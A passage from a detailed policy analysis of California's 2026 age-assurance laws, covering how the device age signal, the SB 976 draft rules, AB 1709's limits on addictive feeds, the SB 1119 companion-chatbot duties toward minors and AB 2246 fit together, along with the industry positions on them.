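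Without such knowledge, the platform has to use an age assurance method. Jones Day's *California Attorney General Publishes Proposed Regulations Implementing Social Media Addiction Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the options in the draft:

- biological or behavioural signals, which would include a face scan or patterns in how someone uses the account
- verified information other than age
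- cryptographic techniques
- government-issued identification, though a platform may not make this the only option
- any method that satisfies ISO/IEC 27566, an international standard for age assurance

Whatever method a platform uses, it must be able to test the method and must publish figures on how well it identifies minors. An inconclusive result does not count as a finding that the user is an adult. Adults mistaken for minors can appeal with further information. The draft sets no minimum accuracy, because the Attorney General wanted to leave room for better technology. The published figures are therefore important, since a prosecutor will have little other evidence that a method is not "reasonably effective".

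The draft treats a declared age differently depending on where someone enters it. A platform may not rely on a birth year that a user types into the platform's own form. According to the California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, minors can easily claim to be adults, and studies that the Attorney General reviewed found that such declarations do not work. Yet an equally unchecked age counts as actual knowledge if it was entered during phone setup. The best defence of the distinction is that a parent often sets up the phone, before the child asks for a particular app. That defence fails for a 15-year-old who sets up her own phone and enters an adult's age, because she will pass a check that would be unreasonable under the same rules on the platform's sign-up page.

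These rules are not yet final. The public comment period closed on 30 June, and the California Department of Justice was still reviewing the comments on 24 November, according to its rulemaking page, *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026). The state's Office of Administrative Law then has 30 working days to review the rules. If that review began after 24 November and took all 30 days, it would end in January, past the statutory deadline of 1 January.

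The Department also has reasons to revise the draft. It predates the final version of AB 1709, and it explains how far a signal's effect extends using the device law's 2025 wording, which AB 1856 has replaced. Any substantial change would give the public at least 15 more days to comment. If the rules are late, platforms must still make a reasonable determination under SB 976, but they will have to judge for themselves what is reasonable, and most would probably follow the draft.

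### A check at 18 for a law that turns on 16

When the device sends a signal, a platform can use it to apply both laws, because the age brackets divide at both 16 and 18. Without a signal, the platform may not be able to tell a 15-year-old from a 17-year-old, because SB 976 requires it to determine only whether a user is an adult.

| What the platform learns | Addictive feed | Autoplay outside an addictive feed |
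|---|---|---|
| Signal for under 13 or 13 to 15 | Forbidden, even with a parent's consent | Forbidden |
| Signal for 16 to 17 | Allowed with a parent's consent | Allowed |
| Signal for 18 or over | Allowed | Allowed |
| No signal, and the fallback check finds an adult | Allowed | Allowed |
| No signal, and the fallback check does not find an adult | Forbidden if the user is under 16; otherwise allowed with consent | Forbidden if the user is under 16; otherwise allowed |

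In the last row, the answer depends on whether the user is over 16, which the fallback check need not establish. For example, a 17-year-old's laptop might send no signal, and her face scan might be inconclusive. If her mother consents to the feed, the platform satisfies SB 976. AB 1709 also allows the feed because she is over 16, but the platform does not know her age. If she were 15, it would be violating AB 1709. The safe course is to refuse addictive features to anyone the check has not shown to be an adult. On devices without a signal, this in effect raises AB 1709's threshold from 16 to 18.

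A platform could instead ask the mother for her daughter's age when it requests her consent. But the draft rules limit the use of data from the age check and the consent process to complying with "these regulations", which would not include AB 1709. SB 976 itself also allows the data to be used to comply with other laws. A short amendment to the draft would remove the conflict, and a second could specify what evidence is enough to show that someone has turned 16.

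The laws also cover different users. SB 976 protects minors *located* in California, while AB 1709 protects under-16s who *reside* there. A 15-year-old from Nevada visiting San Diego may therefore use an addictive feed with her parents' consent, but a 15-year-old who lives in California may not.

### Browsers, open-source systems and older phones

The state expects the fallback check to be rare. Evergreen Economics, a consultancy, reasoned in its *Economic Impact Analysis of Proposed Regulations* (2026) for the Department of Justice that nearly all companies under SB 976 have a mobile app and so will receive the signal. It estimated first-year age assurance costs of $165,414 for all website-only platforms combined, and about $2.9 million for cases where a platform's own information conflicts with the signal.

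Counting companies in this way misses many of their users. Instagram has an app, but the company gets no age signal for people who visit only through a browser. Evergreen's two cost items don't cover these people, or those who use the app on a phone that has not yet prompted for an age. The true cost is probably higher, at least in the first year.

The platform knows the 14-year-old's age whether she uses her account on her phone or her laptop, but she could open a second account in the laptop's browser, where the platform would have only the fallback check. The draft rules require platforms to treat a known minor the same way in the app and on the website, which helps only if the platform knows both accounts are hers. The platform would also have only the fallback check for a user of an exempt open-source operating system, even inside an app.

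AB 1709 requires an age check before a platform provides an addictive feature, not before it admits a visitor, so a platform can avoid checking browser visitors by withholding those features. For example, it could show them all the same page of popular posts, with autoplay off, and check their age only if they ask for personal recommendations.

Older phones will matter most in the months before July, the deadline for offering their owners the age question. AB 1709 has no start date of its own, so it takes effect on the usual date, 1 January, and it makes no exception for existing accounts. If a 40-year-old opens a social media app on 2 January on a phone she bought in 2024, and the phone has no age bracket to send, the platform must find out by other means that she is an adult or switch off her feed.

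A platform should be able to determine that many users are adults without asking them anything. An account opened in 2008 is very unlikely to belong to a 14-year-old, and the draft rules accept behavioural signals. They also require a platform making its own determination to weigh everything it knows about a user, including the data it uses to sell advertising. Young adults and people with new accounts are the most likely to be asked for a face scan or documents, because the platform knows least about them.

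Oddly, this means that the weight a platform must give its own age estimate depends on the device signal. If its software estimates that a user is 14 and there is no signal, the platform must take the estimate into account. If the phone reports that the user is an adult, the platform can ignore the same estimate unless it amounts to clear and convincing information.

### Penalties and the good-faith shield

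AB 1709 carries much heavier penalties than the device law. A platform that provides addictive features to 1,000 children under 16 faces a maximum penalty of $25 million if the violation is negligent and $50 million if it is knowing. Under the device law, the maximum for one violation affecting 1,000 children is $2.5 million if negligent and $7.5 million if intentional. A platform that never requested the signal and showed all 1,000 children an addictive feed could face penalties under both laws. Both the Attorney General and local public prosecutors can sue under AB 1709, so a platform could still be sued if one of them declined to act.

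The device law shields a developer that complies in good faith from liability for "an erroneous signal". It is unclear whether this protects a platform sued under AB 1709. In the text of AB 1856 on GovBuddy, the clause is not expressly limited to liability under the device law, whereas a neighbouring clause on shared devices says only that "this title" imposes no liability for them. A platform's lawyers would argue that legislators deliberately made the good-faith protection broader.

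A prosecutor would reply that the good-faith shield is in the device law's own penalty section and that the act's protections add to those of other laws. AB 1709, which Newsom signed the same day, also treats good faith separately, as one factor a court considers when setting the penalty, along with the platform's size and the violation's severity and duration. That rule would make little sense if good faith already defeated the claim.

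I think the platform has the better argument on the literal wording, but it may not need the liability shield. AB 1709 penalises only knowing and negligent violations. If a 12-year-old's phone reports that the user is an adult, the platform has done the check the statute requires, and the device law deems it to know that the user is an adult. It would be hard to call that negligent without further evidence, such as a parent's email that the company ignored.

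Platforms are less clearly protected when a child uses a shared tablet. If a 9-year-old watches on his mother's device, the signal correctly reports the primary user's age, so the shield for erroneous signals does not clearly apply. The clause on shared devices covers only the device law, and AB 1709 separately requires "reasonable measures" to keep addictive features from under-16s. A prosecutor could argue that a company whose own systems had detected a child's viewing habits should have done more than rely on the tablet's signal. The platform could answer that the device law made the signal its primary indicator of age. How a court resolves that conflict will determine how much of the risk of a wrong age stays with the platform.

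### Warning labels, lawsuits and the e-Safety Advisory Commission

AB 56, a 2025 law, requires social media platforms from 2027 to show minors a warning label about mental health harms when they log on and again after extended use, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The law followed a call for such labels by Vivek Murthy, then the US Surgeon General. Platforms must use the age signal to comply with other laws that apply to them, so a signal that a user is 16 to 17 should trigger the label even when a parent has agreed to the addictive feed.

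Juries have begun to penalise some of the same design features. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligent design by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in a young woman's mental distress, which she blamed on compulsive use since childhood. The features at issue included autoplay and infinite scroll. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta. In the same month a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for hiding what it knew about child sexual exploitation and harm to children's mental health on its platforms. Meta settled with the states in August. Any age checks it accepted in that deal bind only Meta, whereas AB 1709 applies equally to its competitors.

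AB 1709 also creates an e-Safety Advisory Commission of seven unpaid members. The Governor appoints four, and the Attorney General and the leaders of the two legislative chambers appoint one each. The commission may advise the state on how accurate, private and practical age assurance methods are, and on how age limits affect different groups of young people. Its remit covers every online service legally required to check ages, including chatbots.

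California's new commission can only make recommendations, unlike the body it is modeled on, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, which is a regulator. Earlier drafts required the Attorney General to consult the commission when writing regulations, and required the commission to report how well platforms were complying, but the final law requires neither. The commission must still report to the Legislature and the Governor by 1 January each year. The law creating it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its first report with evidence on how the age signal works will probably come at the end of that year.

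## AI chatbots and child-accessible services: check age or protect everyone

AB 1709 requires a social media platform to check a user's age before it provides an addictive feature. The new chatbot law, SB 1119, requires operators either to determine each user's age or to give all users the protections that the law provides for minors. An operator is anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California. *A Victory for Children*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office about the bill's passage, lists "mandatory age assurance" among the bill's requirements but omits the option of protecting all users. *Adam's Law*, a law firm note by Eichen and Leong (2026), describes both options.

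An operator that chooses to determine age must start with the device's age signal. If it cannot get one, it must use the age determination in SB 976, the same fallback that social media platforms must use. That check suits chatbots better than social media, because SB 976 and SB 1119 both depend on whether the user is 18. The wording is awkward, though, because it requires an operator to rely on a determination "made" under SB 976, and a chatbot company without a social media feed has never had to make one. The sensible reading is that the company must make its own determination by the same standard.

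### Which chatbots and companies the law covers

SB 1119 takes its definition of a companion chatbot from SB 243, the 2025 law. According to Orrick, the definition excludes bots used only for customer service, internal research, technical help and similar business tasks. It also excludes video game characters that can discuss only the game, and smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response.

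Legislative staff disagreed about whether general-purpose chatbots count as companion chatbots. Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2026), a June analysis, contrasted ChatGPT and Google's Gemini with companion bots such as Replika. Two weeks later, Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) concluded that general-purpose systems can be companion chatbots, because many use emotional language and recall earlier chats. The second view fits the statute better because the definition depends on what a system can do, not on how a company markets it, and few people use ChatGPT *only* for the excluded purposes. TechNet read the definition the same way and complained that the same rules would apply to a 17-year-old's homework assistant.

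Universities that offer a chatbot only for education are exempt, as are employers that offer one only to staff, but high schools have no such exemption.

An operator can also bar minors. It must still determine users' ages and publish how it does so, but most of the law's other duties no longer apply. Newsom vetoed the stricter 2025 chatbot bill because he feared it would lead to a total ban on minors' use. SB 1119 does not require a ban, but barring minors is cheaper than meeting those other duties, at least for a company with few teenage customers.

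### What an operator owes a minor

From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits minors must give them restrictive default settings. According to the final text on GovBuddy, the defaults limit a continuous session to one hour and total daily use to two hours across all of the operator's companion chatbots. They also turn off push notifications and memory of past conversations. For 16- and 17-year-olds, an operator may leave memory on if it has effective controls to stop memory from weakening the chatbot's safety measures. Only a parent can change any of these settings, and a parent can also block access for a child under 16. If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay in place.

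The law does not specify how an operator should confirm that a linked account belongs to a parent, so a 15-year-old with a second email address might be able to approve his own extra hours.

Operators also need a documented protocol for suicide and self-harm that refers children to a crisis service. If an operator determines that a threat is credible and imminent, it must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. It may not choose to notify the parent if that would put the child at risk of serious harm. A June draft would have required notice to a linked parent within 12 hours whenever an account showed a substantial risk of harm. The final law is weaker than that on warning parents before serious harm occurs, but its requirements are firmer afterwards. An operator that knows of a death or serious self-harm linked to a child's conversations with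 the chatbot must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from:

- encouraging self-harm, disordered eating, drinking, drug use or violence
- producing obscene material or expressing romantic interest in the child
- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or flattering the child excessively
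- discouraging the child from taking breaks or from raising a safety concern with an adult
- trying to diagnose or treat a health problem, unless it is a regulated medical device
- helping the child get around parental controls

Some of these limits will be hard to apply. In an April letter, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), business groups objected that the rule on diagnosis did not separate harmful conduct from general wellness suggestions. The rule on emotional support raises a similar problem, because companies have to train a chatbot to tell the difference between comforting a boy after a bad day at school, which is allowed, and encouraging him to depend on it, which is not.

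SB 1119 bans targeted advertising that uses a child's personal information, but allows labelled advertisements that fit the current conversation. An operator may use the child's age, approximate location and device for these advertisements. The law therefore leaves room for operators to use the age signal to choose advertisements, as the Digital Age Assurance Act does, but a chatbot company that did so would break Google's terms and could lose access to Google's signal.

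Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess its risks to children and take steps to reduce them. Operators must have existing chatbots independently audited by 1 January 2029, with a new audit every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit, but the Attorney General can obtain the full report for cause.

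### What replaced SB 243's knowledge test

SB 243 gave special protections only to a user the operator "knows is a minor". The operator had to tell that user that the chatbot was AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. An operator that never asked users' ages could avoid most of these duties. SB 1119 deletes the duties and instead requires the operator either to find out who is a minor or to protect everyone.

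The deletion also addresses a complaint from TechNet, which had warned that two laws would require overlapping reminders on different schedules. Operators now have a single but vaguer rule, under which reminders that the chatbot is AI must appear "periodically" instead of every three hours.

SB 243's duties to minors end on 1 January 2027, as Orrick also notes, but the new protections do not start until 1 July. For those six months, operators must determine users' ages, but the chatbot laws require them to do very little with that information. An operator that chooses to protect everyone has no new protections to apply until July. Some of SB 243 remains, including the suicide protocol for all users and a warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Companies that already send break reminders have little reason to remove them for half a year, but the chatbot laws would not stop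 them. Ending SB 243's duties to minors later would have avoided this gap.

### Why few chatbot apps will protect everyone

Protecting everyone seems more private, because a company that treats all its customers alike doesn't need to know their ages, but it is very expensive for companion chatbot companies. Adults would face the one-hour and two-hour limits, lose the chatbot's memory and be unable to use it for romantic role-play. Replika sells romance as well as friendship, so protecting everyone would remove much of its product. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to "verified adults", which also depends on telling adults from minors.

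An operator that protects everyone may relax the default settings only if it has actual knowledge that the user is not a child. This wording seems to stop a parent from extending a 15-year-old's time limit, although another clause requires parental controls that allow such extensions. Legislators probably meant to stop users from changing their own settings.

A company with a chatbot app must request the age signal, so it will receive users' ages from their devices even if it chooses to protect everyone. If the signal indicates that a user is an adult, the operator knows enough to relax the settings. Only a chatbot operator that offers its service solely through a website can protect everyone without receiving ages from devices. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, wanted legislators to apply the bill to all users, which would have made age irrelevant to these protections.

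### A 15-year-old on a phone and a school laptop

Suppose a 15-year-old boy uses a chatbot app on a phone that his mother set up. If she named him as the primary user, the signal puts him in the bracket for ages 13 to 15, and from July the operator must give him all the protections for minors. But if the phone used to be hers and still reports her age, the operator receives an adult signal and may give him the adult version unless it has clear and convincing information that he is younger.

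Later, he opens the same chatbot in a school laptop's browser, and the browser does not pass an age signal to the website. If he logs in to his account, the operator's knowledge of his age from the phone most likely still applies, even if it is wrong. If he uses the website without an account, the operator can either use the fallback check or treat every anonymous visitor as a minor.

| How the boy reaches the chatbot | What the operator knows | What it owes him from July 2027 |
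|---|---|---|
| Phone app, with the boy as primary user | He is 13 to 15 | All the protections for minors |
| Phone app, with his mother as primary user | The signal reports an adult | The adult version, unless its own information clearly shows a minor |
| Laptop browser, logged in to the same account | The same age range as on the phone | The same treatment as on the phone |
| Laptop browser, without an account | Nothing from a device | The protections for minors, unless the fallback check finds an adult |

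In the last case, the boy can easily get around the daily time limit. After two hours on his phone, he can continue on the laptop without logging in, and the operator cannot tell that he is the same person.

The result could be different if the school supplied the chatbot under a contract. The school knows its pupils' ages and could share that information with the operator, which would then have much better evidence of age than the phone's signal.

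### Age prediction and the device signal

Chatbot companies had begun to separate minors from adults before SB 1119 passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed several measures, most of which followed lawsuits or public criticism:

- Character.AI, which hosts chatbots with custom personalities, announced a ban on users under 18 and introduced age verification.
- Meta added parental controls and limited which chatbots teenagers can use.
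- OpenAI let parents link their accounts to a teenager's, turn off memory and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress.
- xAI launched a children's mode for its chatbot Grok, with settings locked by a PIN.

Apart from Character.AI's ban, these measures help only if a parent acts or the company already knows that the user is a minor. OpenAI has therefore added age prediction to ChatGPT. This form of age estimation uses account details and patterns of use to identify users who are likely to be under 18.

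Age prediction matters most when there is no age signal. The Attorney General's draft rules for SB 976 accept behavioural signals, so a company could fall back on age prediction. SB 1119 also anticipates this kind of software, as it requires an operator that admits minors to publish a description of how it identifies a user "likely to be a child" and what it does next.

If a phone reports that its user is an adult but the company's software predicts a minor, the company must follow its own information only if that information is clear and convincing. Even accurate software may fall short of that standard, because most people whose phones report an adult really are adults. Suppose a million such people use a chatbot and 20,000 of them (2%) are minors. If the software catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, it will flag 18,000 minors and 49,000 adults. Only about 27% of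 the flagged users are minors, so a flag is hardly convincing evidence that a particular user is a minor. If the software wrongly flagged only 0.1% of adults, about 95% of the flagged users would be minors, and the company would struggle to justify ignoring the result. These figures are invented, but they show that the rate of false alarms matters more here than the share of minors caught.

Conversations can provide stronger evidence of a user's age than statistics. A user who mentions his fifteenth birthday party next week has in effect told the company his age, though he might be joking or writing a story. Chatbot companies hold far more such evidence than game or shopping companies do, so they are more likely to have information that overrides the device's age signal.

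A company may also act on a weak prediction that a user is a minor. Since SB 1119 lets an operator give minors' protections to everybody, giving them to one suspected minor seems unlikely to break the law. Acting on the prediction carries some legal risk, because a prosecutor might later present it as proof that the company knew the user's age. Ignoring the prediction is riskier if the user turns out to be 15 and comes to harm.

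Errors in the other direction are harder for the user to fix. If an adult's phone reports that she is 14, a prediction that she is an adult is probably not enough to override the signal, and the company may not prompt her to change the phone's age setting. It could accept a passport or driving licence instead, which would surely count as clear and convincing, but she would then have to prove her age in a system built on declared ages.

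### Who can sue a chatbot operator

The Attorney General and local public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation of SB 1119 and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. These maximums are twice those in the Digital Age Assurance Act.

Families can sue too, but only if a child suffers actual harm from a violation of the rules on crisis response, safeguards, default settings, AI notices or harmful content. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. Legislators dropped punitive damages from the final version. SB 243 still lets an injured person claim at least $1,000 per violation, but no longer for violations of the duties to minors that SB 1119 deleted.

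A family cannot sue over the age check itself, because only a prosecutor can enforce the operator's duty to request a signal. A harder case would arise if the boy came to harm while his phone reported his mother's age. SB 1119 defines a child as anyone under 18, whether or not the operator knows their age, so his parents could argue that the operator owed him every protection. The operator would answer that the law required it to use the device signal, and that this requirement would be pointless if it could not rely on the result. The operator's argument seems stronger, unless the boy's conversations clearly revealed his age.

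### AB 2246 and services that children are likely to use

AB 2246 offers a similar choice to many more companies. It covers businesses under California's consumer privacy act whose online services children are likely to use. A service can be covered if there is evidence of a young audience, or if it has cartoons, games or advertisements aimed at children. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Online service, product, or feature* (2026) describes the bill as replicating parts of the 2022 design code without the provisions that federal courts found unconstitutional.

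A covered business must either estimate the age of child users or give all its customers the privacy protections for children. According to the text in CalMatters (2026), these include default settings with a high level of privacy and an obvious signal when a parent or anyone else is tracking the child. A business may not collect or sell personal information that it does not need to provide the service, and it may profile a child by default only in narrow circumstances. It must also take reasonable steps to prevent physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. Children can cancel a contract that they or their parents entered into because of a service's design, such as a subscription they accepted because of a misleading button.

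AB 2246 carries the same penalties as SB 1119, but families cannot sue under it. All of AB 2246 takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it may give young chatbot users some protection during the six months before SB 1119's rules begin.

Protecting everyone is far more practical here than under the chatbot law. A homework website that does not sell personal data could give adults the same privacy settings as children and lose almost nothing. A free game that earns its money from personalised advertising would lose more. Adults would gain some privacy in both cases.

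The other option, estimating age, does not fit easily with the device signal. AB 2246 requires an estimate with a "reasonable level of certainty appropriate to the risks" of the business's data practices, which implies stronger checks for riskier services. But the signal relies on a declared age, which is no more certain for a riskier service, such as a dating app, than for a safer one.

### A reference to the wrong subsection

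The final text of AB 2246 tells businesses to estimate age "pursuant to subdivision (b) of Section 1798.501", a reference that Orrick repeats in its tracker. When legislators wrote that reference, subdivision (b) set out how a developer should request and use the age signal, according to the April summary of the device law in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026). AB 1856 then moved those duties to subdivision (d). In the final version on GovBuddy, subdivision (b) only forbids operating system providers from sharing the signal for purposes the act does not require, and it gives no method for estimating age.

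A court would probably treat the reference as a drafting mistake and read it as pointing to the developer's duties. The California State Assembly's *AB 2246 (Wicks)* (2026), a staff analysis for a floor vote, explains that businesses would use the device system created by AB 1043. The literal reading would also leave one of the law's two options with no content. SB 1119 avoids the problem by referring to the device law as a whole.

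The mistaken reference hardly matters to a business with an app, which must request and rely on the signal anyway. A business with only a website cannot receive the signal, so correcting the reference would not help it. Unlike the laws on social media and chatbots, AB 2246 has no fallback check. The business could estimate ages by its own methods and argue that this satisfies the law, but giving everyone the protections for children is safer. The Attorney General may issue regulations to clarify AB 2246, and legislators could fix the reference by changing one letter.

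## The case for asking once, on the device

All four laws rely on an answer that a parent or an adult user gives while setting up a device. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who wrote the device law, called this "a scalable, privacy-first approach" in *Asm. Wicks' Bill to Protect Kids Online Passes Assembly with Bipartisan Support* (Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, 2025). She argued that California had passed several laws to protect minors online, but companies had no standard, private way to find out which users were minors. The California Legislature's final analysis of AB 1043 calls this problem "a basic infrastructure gap".

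The case has five premises: parents know their child's age, one answer replaces many separate checks, nobody has to show a document or scan their face, apps can no longer claim not to know a user's age, and small developers do not have to buy an age-checking service. Legislative staff cited many statistics on teenagers' mental health, but none on how many parents would set up a device themselves and enter the true age.

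Some of these premises would hold even if the operating system checked a passport instead of accepting a declared age. The user would still answer once instead of many times, and apps would still know the user's age range. The case for accepting an unchecked age on the device depends on the parent, who is more likely to be there when a family sets up a phone than when a child opens an app.

### Parents know their child's age

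A parent can state a child's age without any document, and usually has less reason to lie than a child trying to get into an app. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) repeated its Assembly counterpart's argument that the age signal reflects "good-faith entries by a parent or guardian" and that the child cannot change it later.

This works only if a parent sets up the device and gives the child's true age, and the child cannot change it later. The act bars companies from prompting a user to change the age, but it does not expressly require them to lock it. Whether a 13-year-old can open the settings and enter an adult's age will depend largely on how Apple, Google and Microsoft design their software.

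The 2026 laws also give some parents a new reason to lie about their child's age. A parent cannot consent to an addictive feed for a 14-year-old, so a father who thinks his daughter can handle one may enter a higher age.

Iain Corby, who heads the Age Verification Providers Association, told Privacy Daily (2025) that "not all parents apply such measures, and kids find ways around them". His trade group's members sell age checks and stand to lose business if a free signal becomes the standard. But the International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children (ICMEC), one of the bill's original sponsors, also acknowledged that some parents are not involved. It told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) that the bill would protect children whose parents may be unaware of what they do online. Such parents may well leave the setup to the child.

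Supporters reply that answering a compulsory question during setup takes a parent much less effort than finding optional controls deep in a phone's settings, so more parents should do it. This prediction is plausible, but supporters offered no survey or trial to test it.

### One answer replaces many

ICMEC argued that people should not have to give personal information to "dozens of websites and applications" with different security practices when the device could ask once. The TransLatin Coalition, another supporter, argued that long working hours, language barriers and unfamiliar technology make it hard for immigrant parents to manage separate settings on dozens of platforms.

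Both groups were describing the spring 2025 bill, which covered websites and required apps to offer parental controls. Legislators later removed both provisions. A parent now enters a child's age once on each device, but websites may still run their own checks, and the parent may still have to adjust the settings in each app.

Apps could spare parents some of the work of configuring them by changing their own settings when they receive the signal. Feng (2026), in *Delivering safer, age-appropriate experiences on Google Play*, says Google's interface means children can go straight to suitable content without a parent configuring each app. Google lets developers decide how to respond to the signal, but in California they must use it to comply with other laws. The benefit is therefore most certain where a law already requires a particular setting, such as the time limits for chatbots.

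The argument for asking once also favours the device over the app store, because an operating system can send the same age range to several competing stores. It would have been stronger if the signal also reached websites through the browser, an extension that EFF (2026) called "a massive expansion of the privacy and security risks" in the underlying law. Legislators removed the extension, which made the bill more acceptable to a leading critic but means that one answer replaces fewer checks.

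### No identity document or face scan

This premise has the most support in the law itself, which requires no proof of age and gives apps only an age range.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) explained why supporters prefer asking for a user's age once, on the device. Checking documents is more reliable, but users might have to send them to dozens of platforms, and many adolescents have none to send. Estimating age from a face or behaviour requires a lot of data.

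Supporters can point to some outside evidence that the alternatives have problems, though it does not show that a declared age works. France's data protection authority, CNIL, concluded in 2022 that existing age checks were intrusive and easy to get around. Kelley Drye links the move away from checks by individual sites to security risks, including a breach at the messaging service Discord.

There are also ways to check age without uploading a passport to every website. In 2024 Corby's association told legislators that software on a phone could estimate age from a selfie without sending the image to anyone, and that a bank could confirm a customer's birth date with their consent. A device system could use either method and still send apps only an age range.

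Supporters of this approach cannot avoid a trade-off between data collection and certainty. The Family Online Safety Institute, whose members include many large technology companies, wrote that more effective verification requires more data. California chose to collect less data and accept less certainty. Some people may still face a scan or a document request, because a social media platform or chatbot operator may use those methods as the fallback check when there is no signal.

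### Apps can no longer claim ignorance

Companies have long been able to say they cannot tell which users are children. Staff of the Assembly privacy committee wrote in 2025 that the signal could remove that argument. Legally, it largely does, because it gives developers actual knowledge of the user's age range.

Wicks saw the act as the foundation for later laws. In her statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee, she called it "a critical step" towards requiring higher safety standards from social media and other online companies. Within a year, the Legislature wrote the signal into three more laws, which is the best evidence that the signal is useful to legislators, although it has yet to protect anyone.

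A company's knowledge of a user's age is only as accurate as the answer given on the device. If a child's phone identifies the user as an adult, the company can say not only that it didn't know the user was a child, but also that the law required it to rely on the signal. Under the May 2025 draft, a developer that relied on a signal in good faith would also have been presumed to comply with any state law requiring age verification or parental consent, unless credible evidence showed a different age. Legislators later dropped that presumption, but companies that act in good faith still have some protection.

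Companies may also exclude minors once they know their users' ages. In its guide *California’s Online Age Verification Bill*, IEEE, an engineering association that sells age verification certification, expects some businesses to serve only adults because compliance would be simpler.

### Small developers need not buy a checking service

The most detailed business support for reusing the signal came in a letter about the chatbot bill, SB 1119. The California Chamber of Commerce (2026) and four other business groups welcomed the bill's use of the device system because companies would not have to build "a second, duplicative (if not potentially divergent) verification system". Results could diverge if a social network and a chatbot company used different software to estimate age, and the same 17-year-old could be treated as an adult on one service and a child on the other.

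The letter's signatories, who included the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Software & Information Industry Association, took a formal position of "oppose unless amended" on SB 1119 and devoted most of the letter to objections. They wanted a clearer definition of emotional harm and feared that duties owed to "users" would cover adults as well as children. They warned that qualified auditors were scarce and that companies audited under European law had spent millions of dollars on outside fees. They also objected that prosecutors could seek punitive damages without showing harm, a power that legislators later removed.

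The groups gave no estimate of what reusing the signal would save. Small companies that a law already requires to determine age should save the most. A two-person chatbot business, for example, can get an age range from the operating system instead of paying a specialist to scan its customers' faces. It will still need another method for users without a signal, unless it gives everyone the protections for minors.

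The signal adds work for developers of harmless apps. The developer of a free calendar would not have had to buy an age check, but must now request the signal. Oakland Privacy warned in 2025 that complex programming would leave people with fewer free apps. It was objecting to a version that also required parental controls, so the burden is now smaller. The signal may save a small developer a vendor's fee, but IEEE still expects developers to need legal and privacy reviews, as well as systems that can receive, store and act on the signal.

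### What the companies gain and lose

The system divides the work in a way that gives several industries something they want.

| Companies | What they gain | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system suppliers and app stores | No duty to inspect documents or obtain a parent's consent for downloads, and protection for honest errors | The cost of running the signal and sharing it with competitors' apps and stores |
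| Social networks | An age range that another company collects, and a defence if it is wrong | The claim that they do not know which users are minors |
| Chatbot companies | The same starting point for age checks as other online services | Freedom to treat a user as an adult without checking |

Google's position changed the most. *Google's legislative proposal for keeping kids safe online* (Ghanem, 2025) accused Meta and other companies of trying to "offload their own responsibilities" to app stores. Google proposed that only apps that may be risky for minors request an age signal, and only with permission from the user or a parent. In July it still opposed AB 1043, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Opposes California App-store Age-check* (2025).

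By the middle of that month, Wicks had agreed to remove the parental consent requirement for downloads, which Google had criticised in Utah's law. The Senate narrowed the bill further on 5 September. Four days later, Ghanem called AB 1043 "one of the most thoughtful approaches we've seen thus far" in *Google, Meta Among Tech Leaders and Child Advocates Voicing Support* (Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, 2025). The timing suggests the amendments mattered to Google, though it did not explain the change in its statement.

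California's law still conflicts with Google's original proposal in two ways. It requires every app in a store to request the signal, including weather apps, which Google gave as an example of apps that do not need to know a user's age. It also gives families no right to refuse.

Meta had supported bills in other states that placed age checks on app stores, and so mainly on Apple and Google. Pluribus News' *Google, Meta back California’s Digital Age Assurance Act* (2025) reports that Snap and X had also supported such laws. AB 1043 gave Meta much of what it wanted, because another company would ask for the user's age. Dan Sachs, a Meta vice-president, praised the bill for centralising "age verification", although it required only a declared age. Meta supported the age signal but objected to AB 1709's later use of it to limit feeds.

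Lenovo opposed the bill in July 2025 but was listed as a supporter by 10 September (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025). Between those dates, legislators moved the main duties from device manufacturers to operating system providers. Lenovo sells many computers that run Microsoft's Windows, so the change probably shifted much of Lenovo's burden to Microsoft. Other listed supporters include Pinterest and Internet Works, a coalition whose members include Reddit and Roblox. Apple is not listed as a supporter, but it already had an age-range interface that could help developers comply.

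Smalley's *California enacts age verification, chatbot laws* reports that OpenAI supported AB 1043 too. Its position on chatbot regulation was less consistent. According to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, the company lobbied against a stricter chatbot bill in 2025, then joined the children's group behind that bill to propose a ballot measure that would require companies to identify young users. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom that it "strongly supports" SB 1119.

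OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens ten days before that letter, so many of SB 1119's requirements resemble protections it was already building, while a smaller competitor may have to build them from scratch. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI places users in the teen version if they give an age of 13 to 17 or if its age prediction suggests they are minors.

The case for the device could still be right despite these interests. But broad industry support is weak evidence that the signal will identify children accurately, because the companies have limited liability if it doesn't.

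### Supporters' reservations

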